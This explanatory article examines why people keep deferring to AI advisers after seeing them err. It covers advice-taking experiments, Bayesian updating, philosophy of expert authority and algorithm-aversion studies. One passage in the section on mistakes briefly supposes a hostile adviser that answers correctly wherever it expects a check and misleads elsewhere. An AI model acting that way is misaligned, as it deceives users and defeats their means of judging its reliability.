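# Why people keep deferring to AI after seeing it make mistakes

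## What does it mean to keep deferring to an AI after seeing it err?

People often keep following advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems after the systems have given them wrong answers. Psychologists and computer scientists study this by giving people advice from a machine, letting them find out that some of it was wrong, and recording what they do with the next piece. The research draws on older work about how people take advice from one another and how pilots and ships' crews use automatic equipment. In some experiments people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but in others they keep following it.

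An unusually well-documented example comes from the summer of 2025. Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer representing a company in a trademark case, filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. The lawyer for another defendant emailed him a list of the faulty citations, and the court ordered him to explain himself. In his written explanation, he attributed a quotation to a real judgment that does not contain it. Four weeks later he filed another brief, which cited another case that does not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla found in her *Opinion and Order* that Feldman had misused AI in all three filings without checking what it produced, and she entered default judgment against his client.

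The court record shows what Feldman did much more clearly than what he thought of the AI tools. He had given up his subscription to one legal research service because of the price, and he told the judge that before filing the first brief he "didn't have the time" to visit a law library. He also used several AI products, so nobody can tell whether he went back to the one that had misled him. He may have believed that AI was reliable, or he may have thought it was poor and used it anyway.

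### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is the attitude of expecting an adviser to be right or helpful, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the observable act of following advice. Deference is the narrower case in which a person adopts an answer because the adviser gave it, instead of using her own judgement. Someone who reads a chatbot's proof, checks every step and changes her mind has used the chatbot without deferring to it. Researchers observe reliance in experiments and infer deference from it. That inference is safer when the adviser gives only an answer than when it also gives supporting arguments.

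*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people use automatic equipment, describes trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a machine. That attitude shapes the intention to use the machine or leave it alone, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect this process, including workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the machine, and the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided. So an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A person can also distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

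One reason people keep deferring to an AI after seeing it err is that it is available when other help is not. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students called AI "terrible at math" but described turning to it when they were stuck at two in the morning. They had no other help at that hour, and a poor adviser can be better than none. Low confidence in one's own answer is another reason to defer. If a person thinks she has a 50% chance of being right on a two-option question and the AI has a 55% chance, she has good reason to take its answer and still give it a low rating on a questionnaire.

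The gap between attitude and behaviour shows up in experiments too. In a study of 156 people, *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?* (Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2021) found that participants trusted incorrect algorithmic advice less but still moved their answers towards it. The gap was starker in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). After learning that a chatbot had been wrong four times in a row, participants still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Yet when then asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 out of 7. Timing may explain part of that gap, since participants gave the rating after learning the answer to the final question as well. They had also been unsure of their own answers to that question, and people have least to lose by following a doubtful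 adviser when they are unsure themselves.

With human advisers, politeness can lead people to follow advice even when they trust it less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired strangers in Pittsburgh and had one of each pair recommend one of two prize draws to the other. Some advisers stood to win something only if their partner took the worse draw. When those advisers recommended the worse draw without disclosing their interest, 53% of partners took it. When they disclosed it, trust in the advice fell but compliance rose to 81%. The partners said they felt uncomfortable turning the recommendation down, and in later experiments the pressure eased when people could decide in private. A chatbot has no prize at stake, so this mechanism applies to AI only to the extent that people feel awkward about contradicting a machine.

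Overreliance has two meanings in this literature, and a person can over-rely in one sense but not the other. Raees and Papangelis judge each case separately, so a person over-relies when she accepts incorrect advice and under-relies when she rejects correct advice. The other sense compares how much she follows an adviser with how accurate it is. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time unaided follows a 90%-accurate AI on all of 100 questions. She has over-relied ten times in the first sense, but if she couldn't tell which ten answers were wrong, following all of them was still her best option.

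### The judge-adviser experiment

Most of the measurements come from one experimental design, the judge-adviser system. The participant, called the judge, answers a question alone. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's answer. The judge answers again and can keep the original answer, adopt the adviser's or choose something in between. The experimenter measures the effect of the advice by how far the judge's second answer moved from the first.

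Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used the design with photographs of crowds. Participants estimated how many people were in a picture, saw another estimate, and revised their own. The experimenters told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. Only the label differed, so any systematic difference in how much people revised their estimates came from what they thought of the source.

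For numerical answers the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a judge first estimates that a crowd holds 100 people, receives advice of 160, and gives a final answer of 145. The advice was 60 higher than the first estimate, and the judge moved up by 45, so the weight of advice is 45/60 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully. The final answer is a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate: 0.75 × 160 + 0.25 × 100 = 145.

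A weight of 0.75 on advice would be high. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) put the usual average weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3. A low weight after an AI's mistake therefore means little unless we know the weight before the mistake, or the weight people give a human adviser with the same record.

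Averages can also hide differences in how people respond to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu treat advice-taking as a choice among declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. An average weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone split the difference or one in which half ignored the advice and half adopted it completely, a difference that matters for studying deference. The formula also works poorly when the advice is close to the first estimate. A judge who starts at 100, hears 102 and ends at 104 gets a weight of 2, and when the advice equals the first estimate the weight is undefined.

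When a question has only two possible answers, the judge can't choose one in between, so researchers count switches instead. Among the trials where the adviser disagreed with the judge's first answer, they report the share in which the judge switched to the adviser's answer. If an AI disagrees with someone on 8 questions out of 20 and she switches on 6 of those 8, the figure is 75%. Researchers exclude the 12 questions on which they agreed because a person who already had the AI's answer would usually have kept it anyway.

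Switching is also hard to interpret, because people who are unsure sometimes change their minds for no reason. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is zero for someone certain of the answer and 50% for someone with no idea. It averaged 40% in their first experiment, because each participant felt unsure about the final question. The 61% who followed the discredited chatbot should therefore be compared with 40% rather than zero.

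To study the effect of a mistake, an experimenter repeats the cycle over several questions, makes the adviser wrong on some of them, and compares how far the judge moves toward the advice with an earlier round or with a group whose adviser made no mistakes. This assumes that the judge can find out about the mistake.

### How a mistake becomes visible

A visible error is one that the observer could detect. Laboratory studies usually make errors visible through ground-truth feedback, which shows the judge the correct answer after they commit to a final one, so they can tell whether the adviser was right. Such clear feedback is uncommon outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues observe that the outcome of financial or career advice may arrive long afterwards, that a job application may be rejected for many reasons besides the chatbot that helped to write it, and that some historical or personal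 questions never get a settled answer.

People can also catch an error by using their own knowledge, as when a doctor sees that a summary has the dose wrong. Partial knowledge may be enough. Jones and colleagues give the example of an adviser who dates the United States constitution to 1450, which anybody with a rough idea of the century would recognize as wrong. An adviser that contradicts itself gives a similar hint. But people can feel sure and still be wrong. On the deliberately tricky questions that Jones and colleagues used, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer will think that a correct AI has made an error, and may think less of the AI as a result.

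The remaining way to learn of an error is to hear about it from somebody else. Feldman learned of his false citations from a list another lawyer had compiled. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the sources from which people form beliefs about a machine, and a news story about invented court cases is the same kind of source. The effect of a report depends on whether the listener believes it. Reports are also often general, and a person can accept that chatbots make things up without concluding that the answer on her screen is made up.

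These distinctions affect how to read much of the evidence. Many studies cited as showing that people don't penalize errors used errors that participants could not detect. A participant whose adviser has been wrong four times may have seen only four plausible answers to hard questions. When Jones and colleagues withheld feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong was as persuasive on the final question as one that had always been right. Such a result cannot show that people forgive mistakes, because the participants may not have noticed any. Evidence of forgiveness has to come from people who were shown the error or who said in their own answers that they had noticed it.

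People don't always notice errors they could detect. Noticing them takes attention, and a large body of research on automation covers how machines affect it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of checking the evidence. It leads people to act on wrong recommendations (commission errors) and to miss problems because the aid did not flag them (omission errors). Feldman's first brief contains an example of each. He made a commission error by putting invented cases before a court. He also told the other lawyer that his cross-checking software "did not flag the inaccuracies". If that account is true, he made an omission error by taking the lack of a flag as a sign that the citations were sound, though the judge doubted much of what he said about his methods.

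*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Inexperience therefore does not explain why people keep deferring. But automation bias is broader than deference after a visible error, because a person can show it on her first day with a new system, before she has seen it err. Someone who has stopped checking will also miss later errors she could have caught, so she may keep relying heavily on the system without ever having weighed a mistake and excused it.

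### Two findings that seem to conflict

People who have seen an algorithm err tend to choose a human over it, even when the algorithm is the better forecaster. This finding, from experiments published in 2015, is called algorithm aversion. But people have also been found to keep following an AI whose mistakes they have seen, as 61% did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. In a related finding, called algorithm appreciation, people often give the same advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

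Findings of aversion and of continued deference seem to conflict partly because they describe different things. Aversion means preferring another adviser, or using the AI less after a mistake. Continued deference refers to how much people still use it. Someone who followed an AI nine times out of ten before its mistake and six times out of ten afterwards has cut her reliance by a third, but she still follows it more often than not. The available choices also differ. A person deciding between an algorithm and a human forecaster has another adviser, while a person alone with a chatbot and a hard physics question has only her own guess. Whether six times out of ten is too often depends on how much the mistake revealed about the AI's accuracy and how good her own guess would have been.

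## How much should one mistake lower a reasonable person's deference?

How much a mistake should lower someone's deference depends on what she already believed about the adviser. Two people can both expect an AI to be right about nine times in ten and see it give the same wrong answer, yet only one of them has good reason to keep deferring to it. Bayesian updating is the standard way to work out how each should respond. You list the hypotheses about the adviser, multiply your degree of belief in each by the probability of a mistake under that hypothesis, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

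### A steady adviser and a possibly broken one

Suppose a person thinks that an AI has a fixed rate of accuracy but is unsure what the rate is. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of right and wrong answers already seen. If her belief is Beta(18, 2), she should expect the AI to be right 90% of the time, since the distribution's mean is 18/20. Each new mistake adds one to the second count, so one error lowers the mean to 18/21, or about 86%, and four errors in a row lower it to 18/24, or 75%.

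The drop is small because her initial belief carried as much weight as 20 answers. If she had only heard that the AI was 90% accurate, her belief might carry as much weight as two answers. That belief, Beta(1.8, 0.2), also has a mean of 0.90, but a single error lowers the mean to 0.60.

Now suppose she gives a 95% chance that the AI is sound, meaning it gets 90% of questions right, and a 5% chance that it is broken or hostile, meaning it gets only 10% right. The accuracy she expects from it is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. After one error, the weight on "sound" is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and the weight on "broken or hostile" is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The chance that the AI is sound falls to 0.095/0.140, or 68%, and its expected accuracy falls to about 0.64. After four errors in a row, the chance that it is sound is about 0.3% and its expected accuracy is about 0.10.

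The same errors have such different effects because they are stronger evidence against the possibly broken adviser. She already expected the steady adviser to be wrong one time in ten, so a mistake gives her little new information. The other adviser is nine times as likely to make a mistake if it is broken as if it is sound, so every mistake multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. One right answer cancels one error for the possibly broken adviser, whereas the steady adviser needs nine right answers to get back to 0.90.

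She doesn't have to choose between the two pictures, and a run of errors is evidence about which is correct. The chance of four straight errors is about 1 in 1,800 on the steady picture and about 1 in 30 on the other. Suppose she starts out 99% sure of the steady picture and 1% sure of the other, which means she gives the AI a 1 in 2,000 chance of being broken. After four errors, she should be 37% sure of the other picture and expect an overall accuracy of about 0.51. So even someone who had almost ruled out a fault should end up well below 0.75.

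### When the person and the AI disagree

An AI with an accuracy of 0.64 is a poor adviser to someone who knows the answer and a good one to someone who is guessing. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right on a question with two possible answers, and *c* the person's own. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Provided that their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right and she is wrong is a(1 − c), and the chance of the reverse is (1 − a)c. So

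P(AI right, given that they disagree) = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c]

The steady adviser's accuracy after one error is *a* = 0.86. If she is 60% confident in her own answer, the chance that the AI is right is 0.344/(0.344 + 0.084) = 0.80, and she should switch to its answer. If she is 90% confident, the chance is 0.086/(0.086 + 0.126) = 0.41, and she should keep her own. She should take the AI's answer whenever *a* is greater than her confidence, *c*. This holds even if the two tend to miss the same questions, because that overlap changes the size of the advantage but not which of them has it.

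The table shows how the AI's chance of being right in a disagreement changes for someone who is 60% confident of her own answer.

| Errors in a row | Steady adviser: expected accuracy | Steady adviser: chance it is right in a disagreement | Possibly broken adviser: expected accuracy | Possibly broken adviser: chance it is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
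| 1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

She should keep following the steady adviser after four errors. She should also follow the possibly broken adviser after one error, though only by a small margin, but after four she should do the opposite of what it recommends.

A reasonable person may therefore behave almost the same after a mistake, even though her opinion of the AI has dropped. After one error from the steady adviser, the confidence she needs to overrule it falls from 0.90 to 0.86, so she should act differently only on questions where her own confidence is between those values. An experiment in which people keep following an AI after one error is therefore not enough to show that they are being unreasonable.

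The *c* in the formula is her actual chance of being right, which may be far from how sure she feels. If she feels 90% sure but is right only about 55% of the time, as people were on the tricky questions that Jones and colleagues used, she should follow an AI with an accuracy of 0.86, because when the two disagree, the AI has an 83% chance of being right.

The formula is a simple case of a more general rule that the philosopher Adam Elga proposed in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Under this rule, when an adviser disagrees with you, you should think yourself as likely to be right as you would have predicted, before thinking the question through, for a disagreement of that kind. That prediction should take into account the circumstances of the disagreement, such as how confident each side felt, but not the detailed reasoning that led you to your answer, because the disagreement puts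 that reasoning in doubt.

Elga supports the rule with an example in which you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without ever being told who won. You start out thinking she is as good a judge as you are. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge. That would be absurd, because you would have checked your opinions only against your own opinions. A person who marks an AI down every time it contradicts her makes the same mistake. Without ground-truth feedback or some other independent check, she can't tell which disagreements were the AI's errors.

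### Mistakes that should count for more

Some disagreements are evidence that the adviser is wrong, even without an outside check. Elga discusses a case in which two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend may reasonably trust her own figure, because even before doing the sum she would have said that if her friend's answer struck her as insane, her friend had probably made the mistake. She should be less confident if they had often found each other's answers insane and each had turned out to be wrong about half the time.

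An error on an easy question should count heavily for the same reason. In the earlier example, the AI was 95% likely to be sound. If a sound AI would miss only one easy question in a thousand and a broken one would miss nine in ten, a single easy miss lowers the chance that the AI is sound to 2% and its expected accuracy on ordinary questions to 0.12, nearly as large a drop as four ordinary errors would cause. But this result depends on whether the questions people find easy are also easy for the AI. If a sound AI would miss one in twenty of them, the same miss leaves a 51% chance that it is sound.

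When an AI's errors cluster by topic, a reasonable person adjusts their deference by topic. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and eight of its ten errors fall among the 16 questions about dates. It is 50% accurate on dates and 98% accurate on everything else. Someone who treats it as 90% accurate on every topic will trust it too much on dates and slightly too little elsewhere. Elga likewise allows that a person may rate the same adviser differently on different issues, and that errors on closely related questions count against the adviser on the question at hand.

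An error can also come from missing information. In another of Elga's examples, a forecaster gives a low chance of rain because she doesn't know that a listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener shouldn't adopt her forecast, but he can still defer to her judgement by believing what she would have believed if she had known about the seeding. A chatbot that gets a shop's opening hours wrong because nobody told it about a local holiday makes the same kind of mistake. The user has a reason to supply the missing fact next time, but little reason to doubt the chatbot on other matters.

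Evidence of an intent to mislead is worse than any of these, because it makes the track record unreliable. All the calculations above assume that the questions someone has checked are a fair sample of the questions she will ask. A hostile adviser can answer correctly wherever it expects a check and mislead her elsewhere, so a long run of right answers no longer restores confidence. An adviser's interests matter even if it doesn't lie. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

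### Deferring to experts who can be wrong

The calculations assume that a person can reasonably adopt an answer she can't check. Much of modern philosophy was suspicious of this, but John Hardwig defended it in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), concluding that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He pointed out that he believed smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence for it, and that nobody could gather the evidence for everything she believes. He argued that a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

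On this account, an expert's mistake does little to weaken the case for deference. Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry and does not require their views to be true. He grants that even the best experts may be wrong, and that a careful layperson may follow a phoney one. Deference is still reasonable because the expert's opinion is less likely to be mistaken than the layperson's, which is again the comparison of *a* with *c*. He is also wary of errors that laypeople think they have found. They can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is good, so a layperson may have to accept that hers fails even though it still looks good to her. He makes an exception for bias and bad faith, such as when an expert refuses to admit a mistake to protect a reputation for competence.

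That leaves laypeople with few ways to find out that an expert is no good. Hardwig thinks they can spot only the more obvious quacks and must otherwise ask other experts. Goldman is more hopeful. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. He suggests track records may be the best evidence.

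Goldman argues that a novice can check an adviser's track record, even if she doesn't know the answers at first, because a question that is beyond her at one time can be easy at another. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to tell. A novice who sees an adviser get such questions right repeatedly can infer that the adviser knows something she doesn't. In an experiment, showing participants the correct answers lets them make the same check within seconds. Goldman adds that many expert questions have a great many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure a patient, so a right answer is unlikely to be luck. On a two-option question, a guesser is right half the time, so a short run of successes proves little.

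A natural response to an AI's mistake is to get a second opinion, and Goldman works out when one helps. Suppose that one adviser, X, believes a claim H, and then a second adviser, Y, agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If one source is just as likely to agree with another whether or not the other is right, its agreement adds no evidence, and neither does agreement from any number of sources like it. A user who asks a chatbot the same question again, or asks a second chatbot that shares the first one's errors, may get several matching answers that deserve little more weight than one.

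### Should an authority's answer replace one's own reasons?

All of this treats an adviser's answer as one piece of evidence among others. Under Linda Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis, which she restates in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), an authority's belief instead gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons on the matter. A person should treat someone as an authority if she judges, after using her faculties as well as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski allows that an object can have this kind of authority and gives satellite navigation as an example.

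The main argument for the thesis comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Jennifer Lackey sets it out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) before arguing against it. Suppose a person makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. She will make mistakes at the authority's rate when she ends up agreeing with it, but at her own higher rate when she still overrules it. So she would do better by never overruling it.

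Zagzebski also compares how rats and people bet on a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green about 75% of the time, so they are right on only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of flashes. Someone who responds to an AI's mistake by following it a little less often, on questions she picks more or less at random, is betting as the people did. Following it less often improves her results only if she can tell which answers to reject.

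Lackey replies that people can often tell when an authority is wrong. Following an authority except when it is clearly wrong is better than always following it, and a person can apply that exception only if she still considers her own reasons. For example, suppose a person is right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 95% of the time on the other half, while an AI is right 86% of the time on both halves. If she always follows the AI, she is right 86% of the time. If she follows it only on the half she is weak on, she is right 90.5% of the time. Raz's argument assumes that she has no other relevant information, but here she knows which questions she is strong on.

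The two sides disagree most directly about absurd advice. In an example of Zagzebski's that Lackey quotes, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski answers that the patient trusts her belief that the dose is too high more than her judgement that the doctor is an authority, so the doctor stops being an authority for her. Lackey objects that this amounts to weighing the evidence, because a patient who had really set her own reasons aside would have no basis for finding the advice absurd.

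Zagzebski treats ordinary mistakes more mildly. Writing about Catholics who reject a particular teaching, she says that a person may decide an authority is wrong about one matter and still accept it in general, but that deciding this "very often" will weaken the person's belief that the authority is more likely to be right than they are. This fits the steady adviser well, although her theory doesn't specify how fast the belief should weaken.

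Thomas Grundmann defends a stricter form of pre-emption. In *Preemptive Authority* (2019), he argues that an expert's judgement can seem outrageous to a layperson without giving her a reason to reject it, though she can properly reject some such judgements. According to Christoph Jäger's survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Grundmann allows her to do so if she notices that other authorities disagree, that the expert has made a logical mistake, or that the claim has false implications in another field. On this view, she could reject a chatbot's answer because it contradicts itself, but not because it conflicts with chemistry she half remembers.

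Grundmann and a co-author also consider an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye on a certain night. A layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees no comet. They accept that she should rely on her own observation, because anyone can now settle the question by looking, which takes it outside the astronomer's domain. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would then also lose authority if the comet did appear. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the layperson may believe what she sees, so it matters less for errors that feedback reveals than for those a person thinks she has caught by herself.

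Pre-emption also wastes information when the person and the adviser agree. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief supports a claim better when combined with an independent reason of one's own. The disagreement formula can be adapted to calculate the gain. If an AI with an accuracy of 0.86 and a person with an accuracy of 0.60 independently choose the same one of two options, the chance that they are right is 0.516/(0.516 + 0.056) = 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the AI alone.

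Lackey also objects that a person who has relied completely on an authority has little to go on once she gives up on it, because she has had no reason to gather evidence or hear opposing views. In the formula, long deference can keep *c* low. She may then be right to keep following an adviser whose mistakes she has seen, because she never built up a better alternative.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) define strong automation bias as following a machine against evidence one has seen, and weak automation bias as following it without looking at the evidence. They regard the strong kind as unwarranted deference that interferes with a person's autonomy and with the duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. But someone who leans 60% towards one answer makes the better bet by switching to the other when an AI that is right 86% of the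 time recommends it, even though she is going against evidence she has seen.

One of their cases is much harder to excuse. During the Iraq War in 2003, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on its threat classifications even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Incorrect displays point to a fault in the system, and a false alarm could kill friendly aircrew. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through, an operator should fire only when the chance that the target is hostile is above 90%. A classification that is merely more likely to be right than wrong is not nearly reliable enough.

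## When do visible errors turn people away from an algorithm?

Visible errors turn people away from an algorithm most clearly when someone has to choose between it and a human and can't switch later. The best-known evidence is in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments in which people bet money on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. The model forecast better than the human in all five. In each of the four experiments that compared people who had watched the model make forecasts with people who had not, those who had watched were less likely to bet on it.

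### Betting on an algorithm or a human

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores, work experience and parents' education, and predicted the applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates. The applicants were real, so the researchers knew their actual ranks. The researchers told participants that the admissions office had a statistical model, based on hundreds of past students, that used the same facts to predict the same ranks.

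The researchers then randomly split the participants into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another saw 15 of the algorithm's forecasts next to the correct answers. A third group made its own forecasts and then saw the algorithm's forecasts and the correct answers, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's would set their pay for all of the next ten applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer earned a dollar.

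In two other experiments, participants instead predicted each US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. The algorithm's average error was about half the participants'. Another experiment repeated the business-school task but had people choose between the algorithm and a stranger who had taken part earlier. The remaining experiment showed all 206 participants both forecasters and varied only how participants were paid.

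The larger airline experiment had 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, a teaching text that reanalyses the experiment's raw data, reports how many people in each group bet on the algorithm.

| What participants had seen | Participants | Share who bet on the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The algorithm's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
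| Both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the algorithm perform lowered the share of participants who chose it from 57% to 43%. Seeing their own mistakes had no clear effect on their choice, although those mistakes were about twice as large as the algorithm's.

The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report give rough estimates of the effect in their other experiments. In the first business-school experiment, people who had seen both the algorithm and the human make forecasts were about 40 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm than people who had not seen it perform. The gap was about 24 points when the human was a stranger and about 13 points in the smaller airline experiment.

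Some of these people had good reason to prefer their own forecasts, because a weaker forecaster sometimes does better over 15 forecasts. But 83% of the participants who saw both forecasters saw the algorithm do better, and they too were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was about 33 percentage points in the first experiment, and it was statistically significant in three of the four experiments. In the smaller airline experiment, which had only 92 such people, it could have been chance (p = 0.11).

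Many people in the same data kept relying on the algorithm after seeing its errors. In the larger airline experiment, more than four in ten of the people who had just watched the algorithm make ten forecasts, few of which were exactly right, still chose to have their bonus depend on it.

### Expecting too much of a machine

At first, people greatly overestimated both the algorithm's accuracy and their own. In the first experiment, the algorithm's forecasts were within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time, and participants' forecasts about 14% of the time. The table compares those figures with what each group believed.

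| | Algorithm within five percentiles | Participant within five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 18% | 14% |
| Believed by people who had seen neither | 47% | 37% |
| Believed by people who had seen their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| Believed by people who had seen the algorithm's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Believed by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |

Watching the algorithm made people's beliefs about it more accurate, but they stayed too confident in their own forecasts. The algorithm's repeated misses were evidence that the task was hard, which should have lowered their confidence in themselves too. Yet the people who saw only the algorithm's results still expected to be right 33% of the time, hardly less than the control group. In terms of the earlier disagreement formula, they lowered their estimate of *a*, the algorithm's accuracy, by a lot but barely changed their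 estimate of *c*, their own accuracy, so betting on themselves made sense given what they believed.

This doesn't explain the people who had seen both. On average, they still thought the algorithm would be right more often than they would. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence on a five-point scale, they gave the algorithm 2.63 and themselves 2.66. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters bet on the human, and this was more common among those who had seen the algorithm perform. So the algorithm's mistakes seem to have put people off more than their lower estimates of its accuracy can explain. This evidence is imperfect because participants gave their estimates after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

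In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the algorithm to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Even people who had watched it make ten forecasts expected about 15. Someone who expects a machine to be exactly right most of the time will see an ordinary near miss as a failure. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route because of traffic and arrives late. If the detour was her own idea, she will probably shrug it off, but if her GPS suggested it, she may not want to rely on the GPS again.

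*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) described this pattern more than a decade earlier. Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to search photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector. Participants considered the detector trustworthy at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the detector didn't deserve them. People who know why a detector might err expect some mistakes. This keeps them from overreacting when a reliable detector errs, but it also leads them to excuse a poor record that should make them trust a detector less.

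In 1986, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed that people accept that an algorithm will make errors but think a human might be perfect. The 2015 data from Dietvorst and colleagues don't support this, because every group they asked thought the algorithm was more likely than the human to produce a perfect forecast. In the larger airline experiment, among people who thought the algorithm was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

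Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), as summarised in Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), proposed that people become less sensitive to each extra unit of error as errors grow. Suppose that how bad an error feels is equal to the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always off by 4 then has a score of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half has a larger average error, 6, but a lower average score, about 1.7 (half of √12). A person who felt this way about errors would choose the human. This could explain why people choose an erratic human over a steady algorithm, but only if they think the human is more likely to give a near-perfect answer, and most participants in 2015 did not think so.

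People may also see an algorithm's mistake as permanent. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated the algorithm better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but rated humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoided algorithmic advice because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their errors. The formula in the 2015 experiments never changed, so the assumption was correct there. But participants had little reason to expect the human to learn much either, since nobody received feedback during the ten paid forecasts.

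### What a one-off bet can show

The 2015 design measures how many people switch between the algorithm's forecasts and their own, not how far each person's opinion moves. Someone who rates the algorithm slightly above herself, sees it make mistakes and then rates it slightly below herself will switch all ten forecasts, which the experiment records as complete abandonment. If she could have taken its advice one question at a time, the same change of opinion might have lowered her weight of advice from 0.50 to 0.45. Because the bet covers all ten forecasts, she also can't use the algorithm only where her own judgement is weak.

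No group watched a perfect algorithm, so the experiments can't separate the effect of seeing mistakes from the effect of seeing any results at all. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that a good enough record would attract people, and they mention the praise for Nate Silver's election model after it correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states in 2012. Participants also got no feedback after placing their bet, so the experiments can't show whether people who abandon an algorithm later come back to it.

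In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian and colleagues point out that the usual test also asks people to give up their own forecast, and they used a different measure in their study of managers' forecasting. People who are reluctant to give up their own work could easily seem to dislike algorithms. This reluctance probably explains some of the 2015 results, since people were more willing to bet on the algorithm over a stranger's forecast than over their own. It can't explain all of them, because seeing the algorithm err still made people less willing to choose it over a stranger's forecast.

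*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust or overrule some of its forecasts. The researchers asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. This time, participants didn't watch the algorithm perform, but the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use its forecasts unaltered or not at all, 32% chose to use them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

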